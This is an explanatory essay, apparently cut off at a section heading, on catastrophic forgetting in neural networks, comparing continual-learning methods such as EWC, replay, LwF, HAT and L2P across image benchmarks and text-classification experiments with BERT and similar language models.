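# Why language models still forget when continual learning has worked in computer vision

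## What is catastrophic forgetting and how is it tested?

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, occurs when training an artificial neural network on new data sharply reduces its performance on what it learned earlier. The network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. Training changes the weights bit by bit until the outputs are close to the right ones. Because the same weights hold both old and new learning, a change that helps with new material can worsen performance on old material. Continual learning, the research field that works on this problem, studies how to train one model on data that arrives in sequence, with little or no access to the earlier data.

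In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) note that updating a trained network on new data alone does not work, and that companies tend to retrain the entire network from scratch on old and new data together. In *Beyond Static Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) call such retraining prohibitively expensive for a large language model, a network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word.

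### The early experiments

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that new learning disturbs old learning in neural networks more than researchers had expected, which was only mildly. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks, but McCloskey and Cohen found that they did not.

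*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment in which a small network learned the 17 "ones" sums (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) perfectly, then trained on the "twos" sums alone. Within one to five rounds of the new sums, its score on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of the old sums right. People do much better. In a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, and they forgot these pairs only gradually as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a version of that exercise, it forgot the old pairs abruptly, which is why they chose the word "catastrophic".

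Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in networks that psychologists had proposed as models of human memory. He also found that more learning did not steadily improve the networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones, and sometimes made it worse.

French traced forgetting to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise to examples it has not seen. A lookup table with a separate slot for every fact would never forget, but it could not generalise. Psychologists and computer scientists call this tension the stability–plasticity dilemma. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) explain in *The stability-plasticity dilemma* that a network with too much plasticity keeps losing what it has stored, while one with too much stability can hardly learn anything new. A solution must therefore prevent forgetting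 while leaving the network able to learn.

Early researchers differed over what counted as forgetting. McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff counted an item as lost if the network no longer produced the right output. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old material. Relearning was often very quick, even when the network had seemed to forget everything. According to French's review, later work found cases where the loss was more severe.

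### Interference in the smallest possible model

A model with two weights is enough to show the mechanism. Let f(x) = w·x, meaning that the model multiplies each of two input numbers by its weight and adds the results. Suppose it already gives the right output for an old example a, and now trains on a new example b with target y. The squared loss on b is ½(f(b) − y)², and one step of gradient descent (moving the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest) changes w by −η(f(b) − y)b, where η is the step size. The output on the old example then changes by

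−η (f(b) − y)(a·b).

So the damage depends on the step size, how wrong the model was about the new example, and the overlap a·b between the two inputs. The right answer for a does not appear in the expression, because gradient descent on b does not use it.

Suppose w = (1, 0) and a = (1, 0), so that f(a) = 1, which is the correct output. Let the new example be b = (0.8, 0.6) with target −1, and let η = 0.5. The model outputs 0.8 for b, an error of 1.8, and the overlap a·b is 0.8. One step therefore changes f(a) by −0.5 × 1.8 × 0.8 = −0.72, from 1 to 0.28. If training on b continues until f(b) reaches −1, f(a) ends at −0.44, which has the wrong sign. If the new example had been b = (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero and f(a) would not have changed.

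The model could have learned both answers, since the weights (1, −3) give exactly 1 for a and −1 for b = (0.8, 0.6). Training on the two examples together would find these weights. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi make the same point about full-sized networks. A network that forgets the first of two tasks when it trains on them one after the other can learn both when the examples alternate, so lack of capacity isn't the cause. The toy model can also reach the right weights without revisiting a, by changing only the second weight. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) applies this idea to real networks. If the change to a layer's weights is at right angles to the old inputs, the layer's response to those inputs does not change.

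Overlap can also help. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test for this by comparing the gradients of the new task and an old one. A step on the new task raises the old loss if the gradients point in broadly opposite directions (a negative dot product) and lowers it if they point the same way. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) calls these cases interference and synergy, and notes that the test is accurate only to first order, for small steps. In the example above, the model fits a perfectly at the start, so the gradient on a is zero and the test predicts no change, but the loss on a rises from 0 to about 0.26 in one step.

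The 1989 addition task can produce synergy. Ruiz-Garcia (2022), in *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, repeated it with a network of only 16 weights whose structure matched the column-by-column procedure for adding binary numbers. Training on the twos sums then kept improving performance on the ones sums, because both sets required the same rule. The structure was designed for addition, so this is not a general method for other networks, but the result shows that forgetting depends on what the old and new material share inside the network as well as on the order of training.

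Large networks are not linear, so the product a·b is replaced by a more general measure of overlap, which is how similarly the outputs for two inputs respond to changes in the weights. Hidekel and Raviv (2026) use this overlap in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* to derive a formula that predicts the shift in old outputs before training on the new task begins. The formula is exact when only a linear output layer is trained on top of a frozen network, and a local approximation when all the weights change. On two small image benchmarks, between one and six patterns of output change accounted for 50–90% of the forgetting. For language models that also take images, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) derives an expression of the same form, in which a training step on one answer changes the probability of another by an amount that depends on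 the step size, an error term and an overlap term. It cites evidence from Ren and Sutherland that these overlaps stay roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned. The basic mechanism therefore looks the same for images and text. If models in one field forget less, the reason must be how much the old and new data overlap, how large the errors are, how long training runs, or how researchers test the result.

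### Three settings and two baselines

Tests of continual learning differ in the information the model is given at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings and illustrates them with Split MNIST, in which handwritten digits arrive in five successive pairs (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on). *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same settings to text. The text examples in the table are simple illustrations.

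| Setting | Image example | Text example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task-incremental: every test item comes with the name of its task | Given that the digit is a 0 or a 1, say which | Judge film reviews as good or bad, then sort news stories by topic; each test text carries a label for its task |
| Domain-incremental: the possible outputs stay the same while the kind of input changes | Say whether a digit is odd or even, as new pairs of digits arrive | Judge reviews as good or bad, first of films, later of restaurants |
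| Class-incremental: new classes keep arriving, and the model must choose among all of them without knowing the task | Name the digit, out of all ten | Sort a bank's messages into "lost card" or "forgotten PIN", later also "loan" or "mortgage", and choose among all four |

Some settings are much harder than others. In the task-incremental setting, a developer can avoid forgetting entirely by training a separate network for each task and picking the right one at test time, so the interesting question is whether tasks can share a network and whether learning one can improve performance on another. In the class-incremental setting, the model has to distinguish classes it never saw together, such as cats from an early batch and cows from a later one. This has proved very hard for neural networks, especially without stored examples of the old classes. A claim that a method "prevents forgetting"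 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the setting.

Researchers usually compare a method with a lower and an upper baseline. The lower one is sequential fine-tuning, which trains on each task in turn without protecting the earlier ones. The upper one is joint training, which trains on all the tasks at once. In the toy model, sequential fine-tuning ends with f(a) = −0.44 and joint training with f(a) = 1. The lower baseline can be very low. When Hidekel and Raviv trained an unprotected network on Split MNIST with a single output layer for all ten digits, it finished at 19.7% accuracy, about what a network would score if it recognised only the last pair of digits.

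### Scoring a sequence of tasks

The standard scores come from a table that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced. Write A(t, i) for the accuracy on task i after the model has finished training on task t. With T tasks in all, the final average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

[A(T, 1) + A(T, 2) + … + A(T, T)] / T.

Backward transfer is the change in performance on earlier tasks that later training causes. For each task except the last, subtract the score just after learning it from the score at the end, then take the mean:

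[(A(T, 1) − A(1, 1)) + … + (A(T, T−1) − A(T−1, T−1))] / (T − 1).

Negative values mean forgetting. Here is an invented case with three tasks, in per cent:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After training on task 1 | 95 | – | – |
| After training on task 2 | 78 | 93 | – |
| After training on task 3 | 60 | 75 | 94 |

The final average is (60 + 75 + 94)/3 = 76.3. Task 1 has lost 35 points and task 2 has lost 18, so backward transfer is −26.5. The average alone doesn't distinguish this model, which learned every task well and then forgot much of two of them, from one that learned the tasks only moderately well.

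Average accuracy and backward transfer can each mislead when reported alone. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi give the example of a model that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one, and a rigid model with the reverse scores. Both average 50%. Backward transfer distinguishes them, but it gives the rigid model a score of zero, which indicates no forgetting, even though that model learned nothing new.

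Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's own results show how the two scores work together. They trained a small network on 20 tasks, each made of handwritten digits at a different rotation. With one pass over each task's data and no protection, the network finished with an average of 53% and backward transfer of −8 points. With five passes the figures were 43% and −40. Working back through the formulas, the network must have averaged about 61% on each task right after learning it in the one-pass run, and about 81% in the five-pass run. So the modest forgetting after one pass partly reflects how little there was to forget. Joint training on the same data reached 83% with one pass and 89% with five. (Neither score corrects for lucky guesses or tracks which individual items a model loses.)

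### Where forgetting can enter a language model

A language model acquires its abilities in stages, and each later stage can damage abilities gained earlier. In pre-training, developers train the network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of books, websites and papers. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a model that can continue a text but can't yet follow instructions or hold a conversation. Continued pre-training repeats this process on new text, such as medical documents or recent news, and may erode general abilities. Instruction tuning trains the model on pairs of requests and good answers, and if the pairs are too narrow, it can weaken skills they don't cover. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring system (often a second model that has learned human preferences) grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones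 more likely. This can weaken abilities that the scores don't reward. Shi and colleagues use "vertical" forgetting for the loss of general knowledge as a model moves from broad to specialised training, and "horizontal" forgetting for losses over a series of updates across time or subjects. Developers also sometimes return to an earlier stage. In *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and Lee (2024) gave further pre-training to a model that had already been fine-tuned. They found that the forgetting was hard to counter and that repetitive output was a particular problem. Chen and colleagues, whose survey runs to early 2026, still name the loss of general abilities as the main risk of continued pre-training.

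Methods against forgetting, such as mixing old examples into new training or penalising changes to important weights, have scored well on image-classification benchmarks, yet language models still lose abilities when developers train them further. Some early work gave reason to expect the opposite. French's review describes a finding by McRae and Hetherington that catastrophic interference disappears when a network has first trained on random samples from a highly structured domain, and Brousse and Smolensky thought that language was such a domain. Today's language models have had far more of this prior training than any network of the early 1990s. Before trying to explain the contrast, we need to test whether continual learning has worked in vision and whether the abilities language models lose in further training are really gone.

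## What has continual learning achieved in image classification?

Researchers have developed several families of methods against catastrophic forgetting and tested most of them on image classification. On some standard benchmarks, the best methods come within a few percentage points of the accuracy of joint training, but on others they fall far short. A method that does very well when the model is given the identity of the task can fail completely without that information.

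Most of the experiments use small images, such as the MNIST digits and the colour photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The CIFAR photographs are 32 pixels square, with 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. As with Split MNIST, the "split" versions present the classes in batches, and Split CIFAR-100 usually has ten tasks of ten classes each.

### Penalising change

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) holds back changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks. After training on the old task, it stores the finished weights θ* and gives each weight i an importance Fᵢ. It then trains on the new task with the loss

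L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²,

where L_new is the ordinary loss on the new data and λ sets how strongly to protect the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

The importance Fᵢ of a weight θᵢ is its Fisher information, the average of (∂ log p(y|x)/∂θᵢ)² over old inputs x, with each label y drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. Fᵢ is high if a small change to the weight would change the network's predictions a lot. EWC can also be interpreted in Bayesian terms, with the result of the old training serving as the prior belief about the weights for the new training. It approximates that belief with a separate bell curve for each weight, so it cannot represent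 changes to two weights that would cancel each other out.

The two-weight model from earlier shows why the importances matter. The old input was (1, 0), so only the first weight affects the old output, and for a squared loss the two Fisher values are 1 and 0. EWC therefore penalizes changes to the first weight but not the second. Training ends at (1, −3), which gives the right answer for both examples. If both weights had the same penalty (with λ = 1), the model would output 0.28 for the old example and −0.1 for the new one after training, when the right answers are 1 and −1.

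Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same contrast in a larger network on permuted MNIST, where each task scrambles the pixels of every digit in its own fixed way. With equal penalties, the network kept much of the first task but could not learn the second properly, whereas with EWC it learned both.

The original EWC paper did not describe how to compute the Fisher information, and *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) found that popular software libraries use a crude shortcut. On Split CIFAR-10 with the task given, EWC scored 84.9% with the exact calculation and 83.4% with the shortcut. A network with no protection against forgetting scored 69.5%. Many published EWC scores are therefore probably a little too low. An error of this size could reverse the closest comparisons below, but not the wide gaps.

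Learning without forgetting (LwF) constrains the network's outputs instead of its weights. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) first run the new task's images through the old network and record the probabilities it gives for the old classes. They then add output units for the new classes and train only these for a while. Finally, they train the whole network to both predict the new labels and reproduce the recorded probabilities. When matching the recorded probabilities, LwF softens them by taking the square root of each one and rescaling the results to add up to 1, so that 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. This gives more weight to the small values, which hold information about which classes resemble each other.

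LwF needs no old images, but it checks the old behaviour only on new images, which may not represent those the network was previously trained on. Li and Hoiem started with a network trained on a large dataset, then trained it on smaller ones, and it kept good performance on the old task. Another group independently developed a nearly identical method, A-LTM, and tested it with small old datasets and large new ones. They found much larger drops in performance on the old task and concluded that old data was necessary. Li and Hoiem attributed the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks.

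### Keeping old examples

Experience replay stores a small number of old images and mixes some of them into each batch of new training data. In the two-weight model, this would put the right answer for the old example back into the calculation.

A developer has to decide which images to keep, sometimes without knowing how many will arrive. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) uses reservoir sampling. Once the store holds its maximum of M images, the n-th image to arrive enters with probability M/n and replaces a randomly chosen stored image. Every image seen so far therefore has the same chance of being in the store.

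Their method, Dark Experience Replay (DER), also stores the network's logits for each image, which are its raw scores for the classes before it turns them into probabilities. The extended version, DER++, minimises

L_new + α ‖z − h(x)‖² + β · loss(y, f(x)),

averaged over stored images x. Here z stands for the stored logits, h(x) for the current ones, y for the true label and f(x) for the current prediction. The logits preserve similarities that a plain label leaves out, such as how much a 2 looks like a 3. The label term is there because the network may have produced some of the stored logits just after a sudden change in the data, when they still leaned heavily towards the old classes.

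DER++ remains a standard baseline. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) compares against it, with both coefficients set to 0.5 as Buzzega and colleagues recommended. The tests cover digits and chest X-rays. The X-rays arrive one hospital at a time, and only 128 of them are stored.

### Separate parts and learned prompts

Hard attention to the task (HAT) reserves parts of the network for each task. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, give every unit in the network a gate for each task and multiply the unit's output by the gate's value. Training pushes the values close to 0 or 1. HAT then records the highest value a_i that any task so far has given to unit i. On later tasks, it multiplies the gradient for the weight between units i and j by

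1 − min(a_i, a_j).

If earlier tasks used both units, the factor is close to zero and the weight hardly changes. If one of the units was closed for those tasks, the weight had no effect on them and can change freely. The network has a limited number of units, so an extra term in the loss penalizes opening too many new ones for each task.

Serrà and colleagues trained networks on eight image datasets in random order and scored them on a scale where 0 means as good as joint training and −1 means no better than guessing. After all eight, HAT scored −0.06, EWC −0.25 and an unprotected network −0.66. LwF did reasonably well after two tasks (−0.14) but fell to −0.80 after eight. The researchers chose this test partly because permuted MNIST may favour some methods. Many MNIST pixels are close to zero, which makes it easy to find the few weights a task needs and freeze them.

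HAT can only choose its gates if it is given the task that a test image belongs to. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) removes this requirement by combining HAT with a detector called CSI and training each task's part of the network to recognise unfamiliar images as well.

Learning to Prompt (L2P) leaves the original weights alone and learns additional inputs. The backbone (the pre-trained body of the network) is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A prompt is a short run of extra vectors placed in front of the patches. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning*, process each image as follows:

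1. Run the image through the frozen backbone to get one vector that summarises it.
2. Compare this vector with the keys of ten stored prompts and pick the five closest.
3. Put these five prompts in front of the image's patches and run the backbone again.
4. Classify the result.

Training changes only the prompts, their keys and the classifier. On Split CIFAR-100, the prompts and keys add 46,080 numbers, about 0.05% of the model's size. Similar images can share prompts and different ones can use separate prompts, which reduces interference. When Wang and colleagues replaced the pool with a single prompt on a sequence of five different datasets, accuracy fell from 81% to 52%. So forgetting can be severe even when training changes very few numbers, if every task uses all of them. *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) describes a successor, DualPrompt, that explicitly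 divides the prompts into a shared set and task-specific sets.

### Scores with and without the task label

Van de Ven and colleagues compared many of these methods in the task-, domain- and class-incremental settings, with similar networks and training throughout. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent.

| Method | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR-100, task | CIFAR-100, domain | CIFAR-100, class |
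| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 84.32 | 60.13 | 19.89 | 61.43 | 18.42 | 7.71 |
| EWC | 99.06 | 63.03 | 20.64 | 76.34 | 21.65 | 8.24 |
| LwF | 99.60 | 71.18 | 21.89 | 78.59 | 29.45 | 25.57 |
| Replay, 100 images per class | 98.98 | 93.75 | 88.79 | 76.43 | 39.00 | 37.57 |
| Separate small networks | 99.57 | – | – | 76.83 | – | – |
| Joint training | 99.67 | 98.59 | 98.17 | 78.78 | 46.85 | 49.78 |

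When the model is told which task it faces, every method in the table comes close to joint training. In the class-incremental setting, EWC is barely better than no protection against forgetting. In the domain-incremental setting, its 63% on Split MNIST isn't much better, because the model has only two possible answers and guessing would give 50%.

Van de Ven and colleagues suggest a reason for the failure. If a network learns to tell 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3, a penalty may preserve the first skill perfectly, but training never compares a 1 with a 2. Replay allows that comparison by putting both digits in the same batch. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results well, since LwF also fails on class-incremental Split MNIST while replay does not.

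Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, found the same gap on MNIST. When the task was unknown, EWC scored 19.8% and simple replay 90.8%. When the task was given, EWC scored 97.7%, but a network with no protection against forgetting scored 98.1% just by training with Adagrad, which takes smaller steps on weights that have already had large gradients. We can therefore learn very little about a method from a high score on Split MNIST when the task is given.

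The task-incremental CIFAR-100 scores have a similar problem. Van de Ven and colleagues argue that the right lower baseline here is a separate network for each task, since separate networks can't forget. Ten small networks score 76.83%, slightly above both EWC and replay. LwF beats them, but by less than two points.

Replay is the only method in the table that holds up in all three settings, but it isn't cheap and it doesn't close the gap. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a store of 100 per class keeps a fifth of all the data. Even so, replay ends 12 points below joint training in the class-incremental setting. (The joint score itself is under 50%, because the networks were small and had little pre-training.)

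### A frozen network and a list of averages

The scores rise sharply when researchers start from a large pre-trained network. Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, asked how much of the improvement comes from the continual-learning methods. They took a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet-21k, a very large collection of labelled images, and never changed its weights. For each class k they ran the training images through it and stored the average feature vector μ_k. To classify a new image x with features h(x), they chose the class with the nearest average:

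prediction = the k that minimises ‖h(x) − μ_k‖.

This nearest-class-mean classifier uses no gradient descent and stores no images. The next table compares it with other methods that start from the same pre-trained transformer, on Split CIFAR-100 and Split ImageNet-R. Split ImageNet-R has 200 classes in ten tasks and shows familiar objects in unusual styles, such as cartoons, graffiti and origami. All scores are final average accuracies in the class-incremental setting. The replay methods keep 5,000 images.

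| Method | Split CIFAR-100 | Split ImageNet-R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 33.61 | 28.87 |
| EWC | 47.01 | 35.00 |
| LwF | 60.69 | 38.54 |
| Replay | 82.53 | 65.18 |
| DER++ | 83.94 | 66.73 |
| L2P, no stored images | 83.83 | 61.57 |
| Frozen backbone, nearest class mean | 83.70 | 55.56 |
| Joint training | 90.85 | 79.13 |

On Split CIFAR-100, a frozen network with one average per class scores within 0.13 points of L2P and beats ordinary replay. The replay score depends heavily on how many images the method stores. Wang and colleagues, who first published the comparison scores for this benchmark, found that it fell from 82.5% to 67.9% when replay stored ten images per class instead of fifty.

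It is easy to see why the frozen method cannot forget in the usual sense. The average for "apple" depends only on the apple images and the fixed network. Later classes do not alter it, and the order of the tasks makes no difference to the final list. Accuracy on apples can still drop as more classes arrive, since there are more wrong answers to choose from, but the stored knowledge about apples stays exactly the same. Much of the success on this benchmark therefore comes from features that never change. The hard part of the learning took place earlier, in ordinary joint training on a large and varied dataset. (A method called SEQ* gives a matching result for text classification with a largely frozen language model.)

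Freezing the backbone doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. When Wang and colleagues trained a standard classifier on top of the frozen network, one task after another, it scored only 17.72% on Split CIFAR-100. While the classifier trains on the current ten classes, it is penalized for any probability it gives to older classes, so it stops predicting them. The features were as good as in the nearest-mean experiment, so the forgetting happened in the classifier.

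The published figures seem to contain a mistake here. The table lists full sequential fine-tuning with a final average accuracy of 33.61% and an average drop of 86.87 points on earlier tasks. With ten tasks, that final accuracy implies an average of at least 26% on the first nine, so the average drop can't be more than 74 points. The accuracies for full fine-tuning and for the frozen network with a trained classifier may have been swapped. Both are far below the 83.70% for nearest-class-mean, so a swap would not change that comparison.

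Janson and colleagues also tested the frozen method on CORe50, a domain-incremental benchmark in which a network sees 50 objects in eight surroundings and must recognise them in three new ones. It scored 83.2%, against 78.3% for L2P. Wang and colleagues had reported 82.2% for joint training, so changing the backbone apparently brought no benefit here.

### Do the methods learn anything that lasts?

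GDumb, which Ameya Prabhu, Philip Torr and Puneet Dokania proposed in 2020, collects a balanced sample of images as they arrive and waits until the test to train a model on that sample alone. It makes no attempt at continual learning, and it can't forget because it learns nothing before the test. In the comparison on Split CIFAR-100, it still scored 81.67%, less than a percentage point below replay with the same number of stored images. On Split ImageNet-R it scored 65.90%, slightly ahead of replay. It did much worse than replay on the sequence of five different datasets, scoring 71% to replay's 84%, so training as the images arrive sometimes helps.

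*Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (Prabhu, Sinha et al., 2024) replaced learned features with random ones. Its method, RanDumb, passes the pixels through a fixed random transformation, rescales the result so that no direction dominates, and picks the class with the nearest mean. In a strict setting where classes arrive one at a time and the model sees each image once, RanDumb scored 28.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.5% for the best earlier method and 6.2% for DER++ with 500 stored images. Networks that had been learning features throughout the sequence ended up with worse features than a random transformation provides.

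The setting limits what one can conclude from this. A network that sees each image once has little chance to learn good features, and even joint training under the same restriction reached only 33.0%. Prabhu and colleagues themselves suggest that such benchmarks may be too restrictive for studying feature learning.

Split ImageNet-R offers some evidence for adapting the pre-trained model. On this benchmark, L2P beats the frozen nearest-mean method by six points, replay beats it by almost ten, and joint training beats it by more than twenty. The pre-trained features fit photographs better than the benchmark's images of origami, so changing them should help. Janson and colleagues accept this and ask for benchmarks that differ more from the pre-training data.

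But some of that advantage may come from the classifier. Prabhu and colleagues also applied their rescaled nearest-mean classifier to a frozen pre-trained transformer and compared it with two methods that adapt the features. SLCA keeps training the backbone slowly, while RanPAC can adapt it on the first task and then freezes it. The test began with two classes and added one at a time. The datasets included ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that are hard for standard classifiers, and Cars, where the task is to identify a car's model.

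| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen features, rescaled class means | 86.8 | 64.9 | 42.2 | 67.1 |
| SLCA | 86.8 | 54.2 | – | 18.2 |
| RanPAC (improved version) | 89.4 | 69.4 | 33.8 | 57.3 |
| Joint training | 93.8 | 86.6 | 70.8 | 86.9 |

The score on ImageNet-R with frozen features is 64.9%, nine percentage points above the result of Janson and colleagues and above L2P's 61.57%. The experiments differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a better classifier can provide much of the improvement that seemed to require new features.

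When a network can train on all the data together, adapting its features works clearly better than freezing them on the harder datasets, by 7 points on CIFAR-100 and almost 29 on ImageNet-A. When the classes arrive one at a time, methods that adapt their features gain only a small part of this advantage, and on two of the four datasets they do worse than frozen features. Adding one class at a time is an unusually hard test, and these methods may do better when classes arrive in larger batches.

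### Recent results and a fair meaning of "worked"

Work from 2025 onwards has mostly used backbones that change little or not at all. *CIFNet* (Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues, 2025) freezes the backbone and calculates the classifier's weights directly with a formula. It adds up statistics from each task and keeps a small store of old feature vectors so that the classifier doesn't favour new classes. On CIFAR-100, ImageNet-100 and CORe50, its accuracy was competitive with that of methods that retrain the network by gradient descent, and it used up to 20 times less energy. Dopico-Castro and colleagues warn that it may do worse when the new images differ strongly from the pre-training data.

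Yildirim, Gok Yildirim and Vanschoren, in *Unlocking [CLS] Features for Continual Post-Training*, leave the backbone unchanged but allow a little plasticity by training a small module for each task that adjusts only the final summary vector before the classifier. They report state-of-the-art results with an eighth of the added parameters of earlier methods. The frozen nearest-mean classifier has also become a baseline, for example in *Rehearsal-free and Task-free Online Continual Learning With Contrastive Prompt* (2025), where every competing method uses the same frozen transformer.

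Continual learning lets developers keep adding image classes to a strong pre-trained network with a modest loss in accuracy compared with joint training, as long as the new images resemble what the network already handles well. There is much weaker evidence that a network can keep changing its own features over a long sequence of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. Regularisation methods achieve this mainly when they are given the task label, and how well replay achieves it depends on how much old data it can keep.

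The second kind of success matters more for a comparison with language models. Developers who train a language model further usually change the weights that produce its features, and they want the model to keep writing, reasoning and answering questions without being given a task label.

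## What happens when the same methods are used on language models?

Researchers have also tried most of these methods on text. *Pretrained Language Model in Continual Learning* (Wu, Caccia and colleagues, 2022) is the closest match to the image experiments. It compared EWC, HAT, replay and DER++ on five language models trained on a growing list of text classes. Replay worked roughly as well as on images when all the classes had the same number of examples, and much worse when they did not. The text results differed most from the image results for EWC and HAT, which did badly even when the models were given the task label.

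### Sorting text into a growing list of classes

The five models date from around 2019. BERT learned by filling in blanked-out words, and RoBERTa is nearly the same network trained differently. ALBERT is a smaller version of BERT that uses one set of weights for all its layers. GPT-2 predicts the next token, as today's chatbots do. XLNet also predicts tokens, but it can use the words on both sides of each one. ALBERT has 12 million weights and the others have 110 to 125 million, so all five are tiny by current standards.

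Wu and colleagues put a linear classifier on top of each model and used three datasets. CLINC150 contains users' requests, grouped by what the user wants into 150 classes with 100 examples each. MAVEN contains events mentioned in a text, grouped into 163 types, and WebRED contains relations between two things named in a text, grouped into 243 types. MAVEN and WebRED are long-tailed, meaning a few classes have very many examples and most have few, in some cases only 15. WebRED is more uneven than MAVEN. Each task consisted of ten randomly chosen classes, which makes 15 tasks for CLINC150 and about 24 for WebRED.

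The table gives BERT's final average accuracy in per cent. HAT needs the task label, so it has no class-incremental scores.

| Method | CLINC150, class | MAVEN, class | WebRED, class | CLINC150, task | MAVEN, task | WebRED, task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 15.09 | 7.62 | 4.21 | 51.22 | 31.24 | 15.75 |
| EWC | 12.11 | 6.85 | 4.02 | 41.71 | 24.18 | 21.00 |
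| HAT | – | – | – | 34.56 | 33.53 | 21.11 |
| Replay | 82.13 | 57.06 | 36.11 | 92.00 | 39.74 | 59.86 |
| DER++ | 86.29 | 50.38 | 29.42 | 94.71 | 66.40 | 47.47 |
| Joint training | 95.69 | 99.81 | 69.78 | 97.07 | 99.98 | 95.56 |

Without the task label, a model that knew only the ten intents in the last task would score about 6.7% on CLINC150, which has 150 intents. BERT scored 15.09% after sequential fine-tuning, not much more than it would get from knowing only the last task or two. Pre-training on a large body of text did not prevent catastrophic forgetting here, and EWC lowered BERT's score slightly. None of the five models scored above 12.11% with EWC in this setting, while they scored between 63% and 83% with replay.

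(The replay score on MAVEN with the task label looks like a misprint. It is lower than the score without the label, although the label only narrows the choice, and the same number, 39.74, also appears in the published table for XLNet with HAT.)

### CLINC150 beside Split CIFAR-100

CLINC150 and Split CIFAR-100 both have balanced classes that arrive ten at a time, so their class-incremental scores allow a rough comparison between the two fields. The table below compares BERT with the pre-trained vision transformer from the previous section and the small image network that van de Ven and colleagues trained.

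| | CLINC150, BERT | CIFAR-100, small network | CIFAR-100, vision transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of tasks | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 15.09 | 7.71 | 33.61 |
| EWC | 12.11 | 8.24 | 47.01 |
| Replay | 82.13 | 37.57 | 82.53 |
| DER++ | 86.29 | – | 83.94 |
| Joint training | 95.69 | 49.78 | 90.85 |
| Joint training minus replay | 13.56 | 12.21 | 8.32 |

With replay, BERT ends 13.6 points below joint training, compared with 12.2 and 8.3 for the two image networks. Replay closes 83% of the gap between sequential fine-tuning and joint training for BERT, 71% for the small image network and about 85% for the vision transformer. On these figures, text classification is not a harder case for continual learning than image classification.

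Replay looks worse when we count errors. BERT's error rate is 4.3% with joint training and 17.9% with replay, about four times as high. For the vision transformer, replay roughly doubles the error rate, from 9.2% to 17.5%. BERT is also one of the better cases. On CLINC150, the gap between replay and joint training is 13 points for RoBERTa, but 21 for GPT-2, 23 for XLNet and 32 for ALBERT. DER++ narrows GPT-2's gap to 11.5 points, so training on next-token prediction does not by itself rule out a good result.

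The experiments differ in several other ways. Van de Ven and colleagues stored 100 images per class, and the same number would have covered every example in CLINC150. The number of stored examples can change the result a great deal, as the vision transformer's replay scores showed. BERT also had to learn five more tasks. The small image network had an easier job because van de Ven and colleagues trained its lower layers on CIFAR-10 and then froze them, so only the top layers could change, while Wu and colleagues trained all of BERT. Van de Ven and colleagues found that freezing gave similar or better results for every method.

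*Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider mismatch of the same kind. Vision studies have mostly tested conventional networks such as ResNet on classification, while language studies start from pre-trained models and include harder tasks such as extracting information and writing text, so a gap of a few points between the fields means very little. The broad similarity is more informative, because BERT's result did not depend on freezing anything.

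### Rare classes

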